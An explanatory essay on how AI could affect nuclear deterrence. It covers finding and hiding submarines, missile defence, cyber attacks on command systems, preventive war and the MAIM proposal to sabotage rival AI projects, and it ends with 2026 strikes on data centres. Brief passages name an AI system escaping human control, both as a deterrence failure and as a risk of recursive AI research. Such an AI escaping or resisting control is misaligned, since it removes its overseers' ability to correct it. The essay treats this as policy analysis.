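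The loss of one submarine may also help the others survive. If the first one destroyed stops communicating before the others are attacked, their crews may be warned. An attacker can't measure these effects by rehearsing, because a rehearsal against every submarine would look like the start of a war. A president who hears that the system is 99% reliable must therefore ask what evidence supports that figure. Even a 5% chance that the whole system fails would raise the 10% figure to about 14%.

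A roughly 10% chance of retaliation may deter a leader because the loss would be so large. In the earlier example, the attacker gains 10 from the attack and loses 500 if there is nuclear retaliation. A 9.6% chance of retaliation therefore means an expected loss of 48, almost five times the gain. The gain exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of retaliation is below 2%. For that, an attacker facing ten submarines would need a 99.8% chance of destroying each one.

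As in the earlier examples, fear of being attacked can reverse the result. If a potential attacker sees a 10% chance that the other side will strike first and inflict a loss of 500, waiting has an expected value of −50, which is worse than the 10 − 48 = −38 from attacking. Press describes a long dispute over whether even a small chance of retaliation deters. Optimists hold that it does, while pessimists reply that deterrence must also work on a desperate or enraged government. Nuclear states have nearly always sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. China was the exception for years, but it is now building a force that could retaliate with more certainty.

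### Does AI help the side that hides?

Edward Geist, an analyst at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI may be more useful for hiding nuclear forces than for finding them. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews his argument, which starts with unreliable sensor reports. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy may have planted false evidence. To decide which reports to ignore, a system needs a theory of how the enemy deceives, and it can't get that theory from the same suspect reports.

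Geist also draws on computational complexity, the study of how much calculation a problem requires. Extra data can rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but reconciling it takes more calculation. If 20 trucks appear in one image and 20 in the next, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match them. Efficient methods can solve that case, but no known method is guaranteed to find the best match quickly across a long series of images. Lin acknowledges that the difficulty applies to the worst cases, and that approximate answers to ordinary ones may be good enough for a commander. Complexity theory therefore shows that more computing power can't guarantee a successful search for launchers, but not that the search would fail.

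The case for deception seems stronger than the case for detection. A defender knows its own launchers and can test decoys against its own copy of a detection model until they work, while the attacker must guess which tricks it will face. States have adapted this way before. They added decoys and multiple warheads to missiles when anti-missile systems appeared, and used jamming and low-level flight against radar. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that AI could insert false images into satellite feeds or direct underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

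Press replies that AI is good at finding faint patterns in noise and will improve as it trains on more recordings of real submarines and launchers. He also claims that even sceptics concede that commanders will feel less sure of their own forces. Geist himself doubts that a world dominated by deception would be stable in the sense Western strategists have used. Uncertainty about targets gives an attacker a reason to wait, but a defender that is unsure its weapons are hidden has a reason to build more of them or put them on higher alert.

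### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence needs to stop only the missiles that survive a first strike. It would have to detect each launch, track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within 30 minutes. AI could predict paths faster and might learn to recognise decoys. But it would need reliable recordings of the enemy's decoys, and the enemy can hide its tests or deceive observers.

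The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If it fires four at each of 11 warheads, each warhead has a 4% chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one does is about 37%. Against 200 warheads from one submarine, the 44 interceptors would hit about 24. Press stresses that newer radars can protect much larger areas and let a defender fire, check the result and fire again at what remains. He expects defences to intercept a few weapons that survive a first strike, which is a much smaller task than stopping a full attack.

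Missile defense also faces an economic problem. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side that builds missiles wins the arms race. Decoys cost even less than missiles. Winter-Levy cites discussions of an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop only North Korea's arsenal. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

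The old fear that missile defences would help a state strike first also led to arms control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposes MAIM, notes that the superpowers limited such defences by treaty in 1972.

### Disrupting nuclear command

An attacker that can't find every weapon might instead block the order to use them. Nuclear command systems watch for attacks, connect leaders with their advisers and carry orders to the forces. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network, and the Modern War Institute counts more than 250. AI could help an attacker find mobile command posts, but a bunker 700 metres underground may survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knows where it is.

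Cyber attacks are the more plausible use. AI could search for flaws in software that handles warnings or transmits orders, and models have become much better at finding such flaws in ordinary software. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could break into launch-on-warning systems outright, but expects that one could delay warnings or make leaders doubt them. A short delay would matter if submarines and launchers were under attack at the same time, and it could also affect the advice leaders receive in a crisis.

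States protect nuclear command networks more carefully than most networks, and run several on different frequencies and software. An attacker would also need access long before the war, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of an attack. The attacker cannot test its malware on the real target, and its simulation will be only as accurate as its knowledge of a secret system. Defenders cannot fully simulate the system either. Arms Control Today's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current model or simulation captures how the whole system would behave in a real crisis.

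Some states have also prepared to retaliate without orders from the capital. A British submarine commander who concludes that the country has been destroyed opens a letter of last resort, in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear response. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still maintains it. An attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts off their communications may therefore fail to prevent retaliation.

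### Could an AI lead restore counterforce?

Pimpale argues that these obstacles are mostly matters of cost, which AI could reduce. By the mid-2030s, he writes, AI-assisted research and development could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. In his example, the cost of an interceptor might fall further, from $10 million to $100,000, while the lagging state still pays $1 million for each missile. The leading state could then afford large numbers of radar satellites and tracking drones, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He also thinks more accurate, low-yield weapons would reduce the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, weakening the moral barrier to launching one.

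Pimpale's main evidence for his forecast of a tenfold cost reduction includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the remaining costs would be 31% to 51% of the original, making the product two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs, which include materials, technicians and launch operations, by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies that the price of bought-in parts includes a great deal of engineering work. A device that a satellite uses to measure its orientation can cost more than $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on defence products, because security rules and paperwork raise their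 cost. His forecast depends on savings all along the supply chain, and he admits that experiments would eventually limit the speed of research.

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would still need two to five years to build these systems, which may be long enough for a rival to match the model the leader started with. The rival does not need to match every invention, because it can put up netting or build decoys while the leader is still launching satellites. But submarines take far longer to replace, and if the leader's methods suddenly defeated them, the rival would have to depend on its other forces.

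Lieber and Press claim that technology has already made disarming strikes more feasible, especially against small arsenals. Pimpale's claim depends on one country gaining and holding a large AI lead. In both accounts, harm is expected before anyone can carry out such a strike, because a government that fears for its deterrent may build more weapons or adopt launch on warning. Pimpale adds that it might try to sabotage the leading country's AI.

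Some writers compare the first state to develop superintelligence, an AI better than people at every intellectual task, with the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute considers the comparison useful but incomplete. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet test, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe the evidence. A superintelligence would leave no similar trace, and its military effects might take years to spread. An AI leader's main rivals also already have hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none in 1945. Even the American monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948.

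### Four ways deterrence could fail

Losing the means to retaliate is only one way that AI could defeat deterrence. In a preprint of November 2025 from Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, distinguish four:

- **No response.** A breakthrough prevents the United States from answering an attack.
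- **No attribution.** The victim can't establish who attacked, perhaps because the weapon was a slow-acting pathogen or a cyber attack hidden by disinformation.
- **Changed escalation.** A minor clash grows quickly into a major war, or a state attacks a rival's AI infrastructure because neither knows where the other's limits lie.
- **No one to deter.** The attacker is an AI system outside human control, which may not respond to threats as a government would.

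The three routes to a disarming strike all belong to the first category. Uncertain attribution can undermine deterrence even if every submarine is safe, because a victim is unlikely to fire at a country it can't identify. If an attacker thinks it has a 5% chance of being identified, *r* can hardly exceed 0.05.

Generous and colleagues doubt that current American nuclear forces could adapt fast enough to a sudden breakthrough. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is expected to finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing a wider range of weapons that do not share the same weaknesses, though they accept that this could start an arms race. Press also recommends variety, because an attacker would then have to hit hardened silos and track moving launchers at the same time.

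### Britain and France

Britain's nuclear force is entirely submarine-based, while France also has air-launched missiles. Each country has four missile submarines and normally keeps at least one at sea. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* points out that if only one is on patrol, its loss or silence could remove the whole sea-based force. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each submarine, a single boat has a 10% chance of surviving. With one British and one French boat at sea, the chance that at least one survives is 19%, compared with 65% for the fleet of ten. Missile defences would also find it easier to stop a small salvo from one boat.

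Pimpale thinks that only the United States and China could attempt an AI-enabled disarming strike in the 2030s. He thinks Russia, the main country British and French nuclear forces exist to deter, would depend on open models several years behind the frontier. Russia would also have to put sensors and drones in the right waters. Submarines would be most vulnerable when leaving a known base or passing through a narrow strait, where the search area is small.

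Press suggests that a country with advanced technology and a limited budget combine nuclear cruise missiles on attack submarines, air-delivered weapons in hardened shelters and mobile missiles on land. France already has part of this mix, but Britain would have to build it at great expense. Decoy drones and a second submarine on patrol during a crisis would be quicker to deploy, if the submarine is ready to sail.

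British and French submarines also make it harder to disarm the Alliance as a whole. Adding one from each country to ten American submarines at sea raises the chance that at least one survives from 65% to 72% if the attacker is 90% effective against each submarine, and from about 10% to 11% if it is 99% effective. The added submarines strengthen deterrence only if the attacker expects Britain and France to retaliate for an attack on the United States, which Pimpale calls extremely unclear.

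## Would a state strike first to stop a rival's AI lead?

A government that expects a rival's AI to defeat its forces in five years may be tempted to attack while those forces still work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite two nuclear precedents for what leaders might consider if a rival neared an AI breakthrough. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built arsenals.

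### Promises that a rising state cannot make

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines why governments fight even though war destroys things both sides value. Two governments that agreed on a war's likely outcome could divide the stakes accordingly and avoid the destruction. One reason they may fail is that a state growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong. The declining state may then attack because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Robert Powell later showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause this commitment problem in several kinds of conflict.

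In Schelling's house sale, a third party held the buyer to the bet, but great powers have no such third party. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field. They think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leading state can't credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If, as that case assumes, superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a rival has strong reasons to fight before it loses the race.

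### A worked example

In a simple model, two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The prizes stand for whatever the states dispute, such as territory, trade or influence. One state is rising because its AI is improving, and the other is in relative decline. If they fight today, the winner keeps both prizes. War costs the declining state *c*, which is at most 0.3. That state would win with probability *w* today but only *w − d* tomorrow, so *d* measures how far AI shifts the balance. The rising state sets the terms of any settlement, but today it can concede at most today's prize.

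Fighting today is worth 2w − c to the declining state. If it waits, a war tomorrow over the remaining prize would be worth w − d − c, so the rising state will offer that much and no more. War today beats the best available peace when

2w − c > 1 + (w − d) − c

which simplifies to w + d > 1.

If w = 0.7 and d = 0.4, war yields 1.4 − c and the best peace 1.3 − c, so the declining state fights. If d = 0.2, the best peace yields 1.5 − c, and the rising state can avoid war by conceding 0.9 of today's prize. The cost of war, c, doesn't affect the choice because it lowers both payoffs equally. The declining state bears it directly if it fights today and gets worse terms tomorrow if it doesn't, since the rising state knows that fighting would hurt its opponent.

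When d = 0.4, the rising state could close the gap by giving the declining state an extra 0.1 tomorrow. It would gladly promise this, because war would hurt it too. But it would have no reason to keep the promise when tomorrow came, and the declining state knows this.

The declining state must act on its own estimate of d. If it sees a 50% chance of a shift of 0.4 and otherwise expects no change, its average estimate is 0.2 and it keeps the peace. War becomes the better choice only if it is more than 75% sure of the shift. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study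 which conditions make such a war more likely, and the newsletter Import AI summarises the answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

Whether China would act to stop an American AI lead might depend as much on its beliefs about AI as on American progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will monitor American AI closely and competently. It also notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If that scepticism lasts, China may not act even if the American lead is real.

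The limit on c matters because it ensures that the declining state would fight tomorrow if it received nothing. If c = 0.5 and its chance of winning tomorrow is 0.3, it wouldn't fight, so the rising state could take the whole of tomorrow's prize. The declining state would still choose peace, because the best peace is worth 1 to it and war today is worth only 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9.

Nuclear weapons push c far above 0.5, as long as both sides can still retaliate. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not change this, because a disarming strike would still be too hard to rehearse and too easy to evade. If he is right, preventive war between well-prepared nuclear powers would remain a terrible choice, even for a state that was losing every other kind of competition.

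### When sabotage pays and war does not

Sabotage costs much less than war. Let *b* be the chance that an operation cancels the shift in power, and *k* its cost to the saboteur. Holding today's settlement fixed, success raises the declining state's share tomorrow by d, so sabotage pays when

b × d > k

If b = 0.5, d = 0.2 and k = 0.05, the expected gain from sabotage is 0.1, twice the cost. War was not worthwhile in this case, so a government can have good reason to hack a rival's training run without having any reason to invade. The declining state may gain nothing overall, however, because a rising state that expects the sabotage can keep the peace by conceding 0.85 today instead of 0.9, which cancels the net gain. But once the two have settled, the declining state still does better by carrying out the sabotage.

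Sabotage can also replace war. When d = 0.4, it adds 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.15 to the best peace, raising it to 1.45 − c, just above the 1.4 − c from fighting. If better security then cuts b to 0.3, the best peace falls to 1.37 − c and the declining state prefers war again. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect something like this from countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, if they lose hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

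### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Second-strike forces restrain a nuclear attacker, but nothing equivalent restrains a state that is about to deploy AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two cases formally. A nuclear first strike pays only if the attacker's gain exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π) × H) / π

where I is the cost of acting, π the chance of disarming the enemy and H the harm if the strike fails. If I = 10, π = 0.5 and H = 500, the gain must exceed 520. Doubling H raises the threshold to 1,020. In the same model, the threshold for deploying AGI doesn't depend on H at all. No rival can threaten a second strike, and a state that holds back gets no protection from a catastrophe that its rival may cause anyway.

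MAIM tries to supply the missing threat by targeting an AI project before anyone can deploy the result. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the claim that superintelligence would speed up all military research. A state that alone possessed it might gain what they call subnuclear dominance, the ability to subdue rivals without disabling their nuclear forces. It might also gain a strategic monopoly, in which those forces no longer protected the rivals.

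"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the likeliest route to a decisive lead is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Its example is a system that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. A lead of a few months, which would ordinarily wear away, could then become decisive.

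The developers might also lose control of such a system. Rivals would therefore be in danger whether the project went well or badly, and Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that no major power would wait to find out. They also think a major power could intervene fairly easily. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

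The proposal orders possible attacks on a ladder, from the least to the most severe:

1. Espionage against developers' messages, personal devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers steal the trained model, corrupt its training or make chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks that delete code or disable a data centre or its power plant.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
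5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centres at once and threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower rungs of the escalation ladder give the other side a chance to back down, but only if both governments understand the ladder. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to explain in advance how they would respond to dangerous projects, develop better cyberattacks so that nobody has to use missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. Stopping chip smuggling would keep powerful AI projects out of the hands of groups that may not respond to threats. Transparency measures, including inspections, would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots, and joint off-switches could let them stop a project together.

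*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that states agree not to fortify data centres, so that AI projects stay vulnerable to attack, as the superpowers did under the 1972 limits on missile defences. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would exist alongside mutual assured destruction (MAD) but work differently. Under MAD, either nuclear power could destroy the other even after being attacked.

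| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| **Timing of the response** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What the target loses** | Its cities and much of its population | At first, only the AI project |
| **What the threat depends on** | Nuclear forces that survive a first strike | Successful spying and sabotage |
| **Intended duration** | Indefinite | Some years |

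Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison with MAD pedagogical and say MAIM more closely resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether the original proposal predicts or recommends such a stand-off. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they don't advocate attacks. They describe a danger they think already exists and suggest how to manage it.

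Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that those who favour racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, where the numbers only rank the outcomes, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is therefore better whatever the other state does. If a threat of sabotage reduced the payoff from racing alone to less than 3, each state would hold back if it expected the other to do so. It would still race if it expected the other to race, because 2 is better than nothing, so MAIM would also need each state to trust the other to hold back.

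### Where would states draw the line?

A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could approach superintelligence without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. Lonergan similarly doubts that anyone can define a threshold for deterring AI development.

*Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) argues that the red line Hendrycks suggested, thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, comes too late, because software that writes code for ordinary customers may be only a short step from software that designs its own successor. An earlier line would be hard to draw. A model trained to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and its developers can't predict how much better. They can also make it more capable after training by connecting it to new tools.

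Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation is a clear enough case. They say most projections put the time from that point to superintelligence at months or years, and they reject a critic's suggestion that it might take only days or weeks. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

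The power grid is weak evidence, since rivals may have had little reason to attack it in peacetime. Everyone also notices a blackout, whereas if AI does 60% of a laboratory's research one year and 75% the next, its rivals may not know that anything has changed, and no particular percentage marks when they should attack. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. That would make violations easier to detect, but it would also delay many civilian benefits.

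### Could a rival see the project in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes that American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that put China ahead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built for much less than its American competitors spent, and senior officials in Washington said they were surprised.

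Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. If one project in 20 is close to a recursion, and spies raise the alarm for 80% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones, about 30% of the alarms will be genuine. A government that sabotaged a project after every alarm would hit more than two harmless projects for every dangerous one.

Spies would also have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites, and Chinese ones are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. Spying is also dangerous, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress may be able to steal its work. If each side believes that the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Schelling studied the same reciprocal fear between states armed with missiles.

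Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that the threat of sabotage would push rivals to be more transparent with each other. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs a credible threat to obtain inspections, but can't make one until inspections allow it to detect violations. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but MIRI calls that a form of blackmail that the target would have reason to resist.

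The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but less so about whether MAIM reduces it. Uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a government with a sabotage operation ready can act on a false alarm that it might otherwise have spent weeks checking. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that uncertainty is the main danger and that faster, more open development might shorten the period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is already making developers careless.

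### How much would sabotage destroy?

Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good copy if something goes wrong. Wildeford and Delaney note that a victim of sabotage can also rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. MIRI compares possible attacks on AI hardware with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and says Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's researcher had seen, covert American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them, though MIRI admits this is a small sample.

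Losing 11% of training compute would set a developer back about two weeks, and losing 90% would set it back a little over eight months, on the scale that Ho and his co-authors fitted. These figures ignore rebuilding time and lost experiments, so the real delays could be longer. An eight-month delay would be enough to wipe out the US lead over China, which Wildeford and Delaney put at about six months.

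A state may gain from delaying a rival's AI project even if the threat of delay doesn't deter the rival. If success is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 5, it will try whenever it sees more than a 5% chance of success. Sabotage that cuts the chance from 50% to 10% would leave the project worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A state that gives up its project under threat loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may carry on and see whether the attack comes.

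Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection. It might choose a less dangerous method than recursive self-improvement, and fortifying its data centres and refusing to negotiate would reveal more about its intentions. They also doubt that any government would persist at all costs. But the threat that would do the most harm to a government that persisted is at the top of the escalation ladder, where attacks spread beyond AI. MIRI observes that MAIM then changes from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, which is usually less stable.

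### Who carried out the attack?

Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style or way of operating, so a victim might blame the wrong attacker. Wildeford and Delaney see this as another difference from a nuclear strike, after which the victim would usually know whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason not to start the project, whoever the saboteur might be.

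Covert sabotage works for deterring a project, but it works less well for sending the signals that Hendrycks and Khoja want. They suggest that early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line, but *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends methods that victims could mistake for ordinary training failures. If developers blame a failed run on a software bug, they have lost time without receiving any warning. If they suspect sabotage but can't tell whether it came from Beijing or Moscow, they don't know which government to negotiate with.

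Uncertainty also protects the saboteur, since k in the worked example stays low as long as the victim can't identify the attacker. Mueller points out that threats of punishment are therefore a poor defence against covert attacks on AI projects, though they may work against an obvious missile strike.

### Would the fight stop at the data centre?

The 2018 American nuclear posture review said that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American AI dominance to the risk of nuclear war, which would make their threat to sabotage American projects hard to believe. In the earlier example of ten submarines, the attacker lost 50 times as much from retaliation as it stood to gain from attacking. If a saboteur in the present example would lose 50 in a nuclear war, even a 0.1% chance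 of causing one adds 0.05 to k and eliminates the profit from sabotage.

Rehman and his co-authors call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits a state that tries to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage can be a proportionate act of self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand what superintelligence could do, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

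Opinion had not changed much by September 2026, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes on how the United States might respond if China were about to reach AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes suggested that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and described missile and bomb attacks as the final and most dangerous option. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, replied that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that both countries had nuclear weapons. The editorial is not a statement of military policy, but it gives little sign that Beijing would treat a strike on a data centre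 as one step in an agreed sequence of escalation. Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centres.

Other analysts would rather make AI projects harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces able to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance alongside resilience. Both conflict with MAIM's advice to leave data centres exposed.

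Resilience lowers b, and the effect depends on what the declining state would do instead of sabotage. When d = 0.2, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.2 makes sabotage unprofitable, and the declining state already prefers peace to war. When d = 0.4 and war would do little damage, the same cut removes sabotage as an alternative to fighting. When war would do great damage, the declining state won't fight in either case. Resilience therefore looks like the better policy between nuclear powers that trust their ability to retaliate, but the argument for leaving data centres exposed is stronger if AI threatens that ability. Governments can't be sure of d in advance, so they would be choosing between these policies partly by guesswork.

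### How long could it last?

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect MAIM to last for decades. They hope the stand-off will give states a reason to accept inspections, and that this might eventually lead to a slow, internationally supervised recursion with shared benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja write of holding off dangerous projects "for some years" until states can build a more stable arrangement.

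States may not be able to sabotage rivals' AI projects for much longer. AI companies can improve their poor security, and their projects may become easier to hide. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, few enough to go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Developers could also divide training among several sites. A government that had relied on hackers might then have to choose between doing nothing and striking targets it couldn't reliably find.

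Sabotage would not solve the commitment problem. It would delay the day when the rising state becomes strong enough to break its promises, but it would not make those promises believable. Unless governments used the delay to agree on limits that each could check, the declining state would face the same choice again, perhaps with a larger shift in power to fear and no easy way to prevent it.

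## What happens when data centres become targets?

Advocates of sabotage see data centres as the place to stop a dangerous AI project. In 2026, Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres, but in wars that had begun for other reasons.

### Why compute is easy to hit

Unlike a missile launcher or a submarine, a data centre can't move. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, a Scientific American article published in Ukrainian, describes data centres as huge buildings full of very expensive equipment, often in remote places. Industry security standards are mostly meant to keep intruders out and do little against drones. The largest sites are also getting larger, and a single AI campus can need as much electricity as a midsize city, according to PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026).

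The Russian technology company Yandex is an example of how concentrated AI computing can be. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, counts six Yandex data centres in Russia. The one at Sasovo reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex used to train AI models. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) places another supercomputer at Vladimir. Ukrainian drones hit Sasovo on 8 October, a site at Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Yandex then removed the locations of some of its data centres from its online maps.

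An attacker can shut down a data centre without touching the chips by cutting its electricity, cooling or network cables. Substations, generators and cooling units usually stand in the open.

Chip factories are even more concentrated. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. A war or blockade there would leave existing data centres intact but cut off most new advanced chips. A company in Europe could then rebuild a bombed data centre within a year but lack the chips to fill it.

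### How long repairs take

Kunertova writes that an adversary can attack military AI by stealing a model, corrupting its training data, jamming the links that carry its results, or damaging data centres, cables and satellites. Recovery times vary widely, and the figures below are rough.

| Loss | Likely recovery time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed radio link | Minutes | The jammer stops or the unit changes frequency |
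| Software and data, with a clean copy | Days to weeks | Finding and removing the intruder |
| Local electricity | Hours to days, but much longer for large transformers | Spare parts |
| Cable at sea | Weeks | Repair ships and safe waters |
| Servers and cooling equipment | Months | Deliveries of equipment |
| Data without a copy | Never | |
| Advanced chip factory | Years | Specialised machines and trained staff |

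The overnight raid on Vladimir damaged substations as well as the data centre. According to the Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*, the governor said crews had restored about 80% of the affected electricity supply by Sunday morning. The data centre stayed shut, and a source quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant said Yandex might need up to six months to replace damaged equipment.

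The harm from a cyber attack depends mostly on whether the victim has copies of its data. CEPA, a Washington think tank, compares two Russian attacks on Ukraine. NotPetya, which spread in 2017 through an update to accounting software, permanently destroyed data, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. FoxBlade, launched the day before the 2022 invasion, largely failed because Ukraine and its technology suppliers repaired most of the damage and moved threatened services to the cloud.

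Electromagnetic attacks can also do permanent damage. A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces a pulse that can burn out electronics over a wide area, and directed-energy weapons can do something similar at short range. Recovery would then depend on replacement chips. Nobody has used a nuclear pulse against modern data centres, so any estimate of how long recovery would take is guesswork. Experts whom Kunertova consulted considered such an attack highly escalatory.

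### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides each of its regions into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others. Its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three zones.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. Iran retaliated against Gulf states with drones and missiles, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026), a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. On 1 March AWS said only that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the UAE and started a fire. The next day, in a statement reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, it said that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third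 in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power loss and further damage from the water used to fight the fires.

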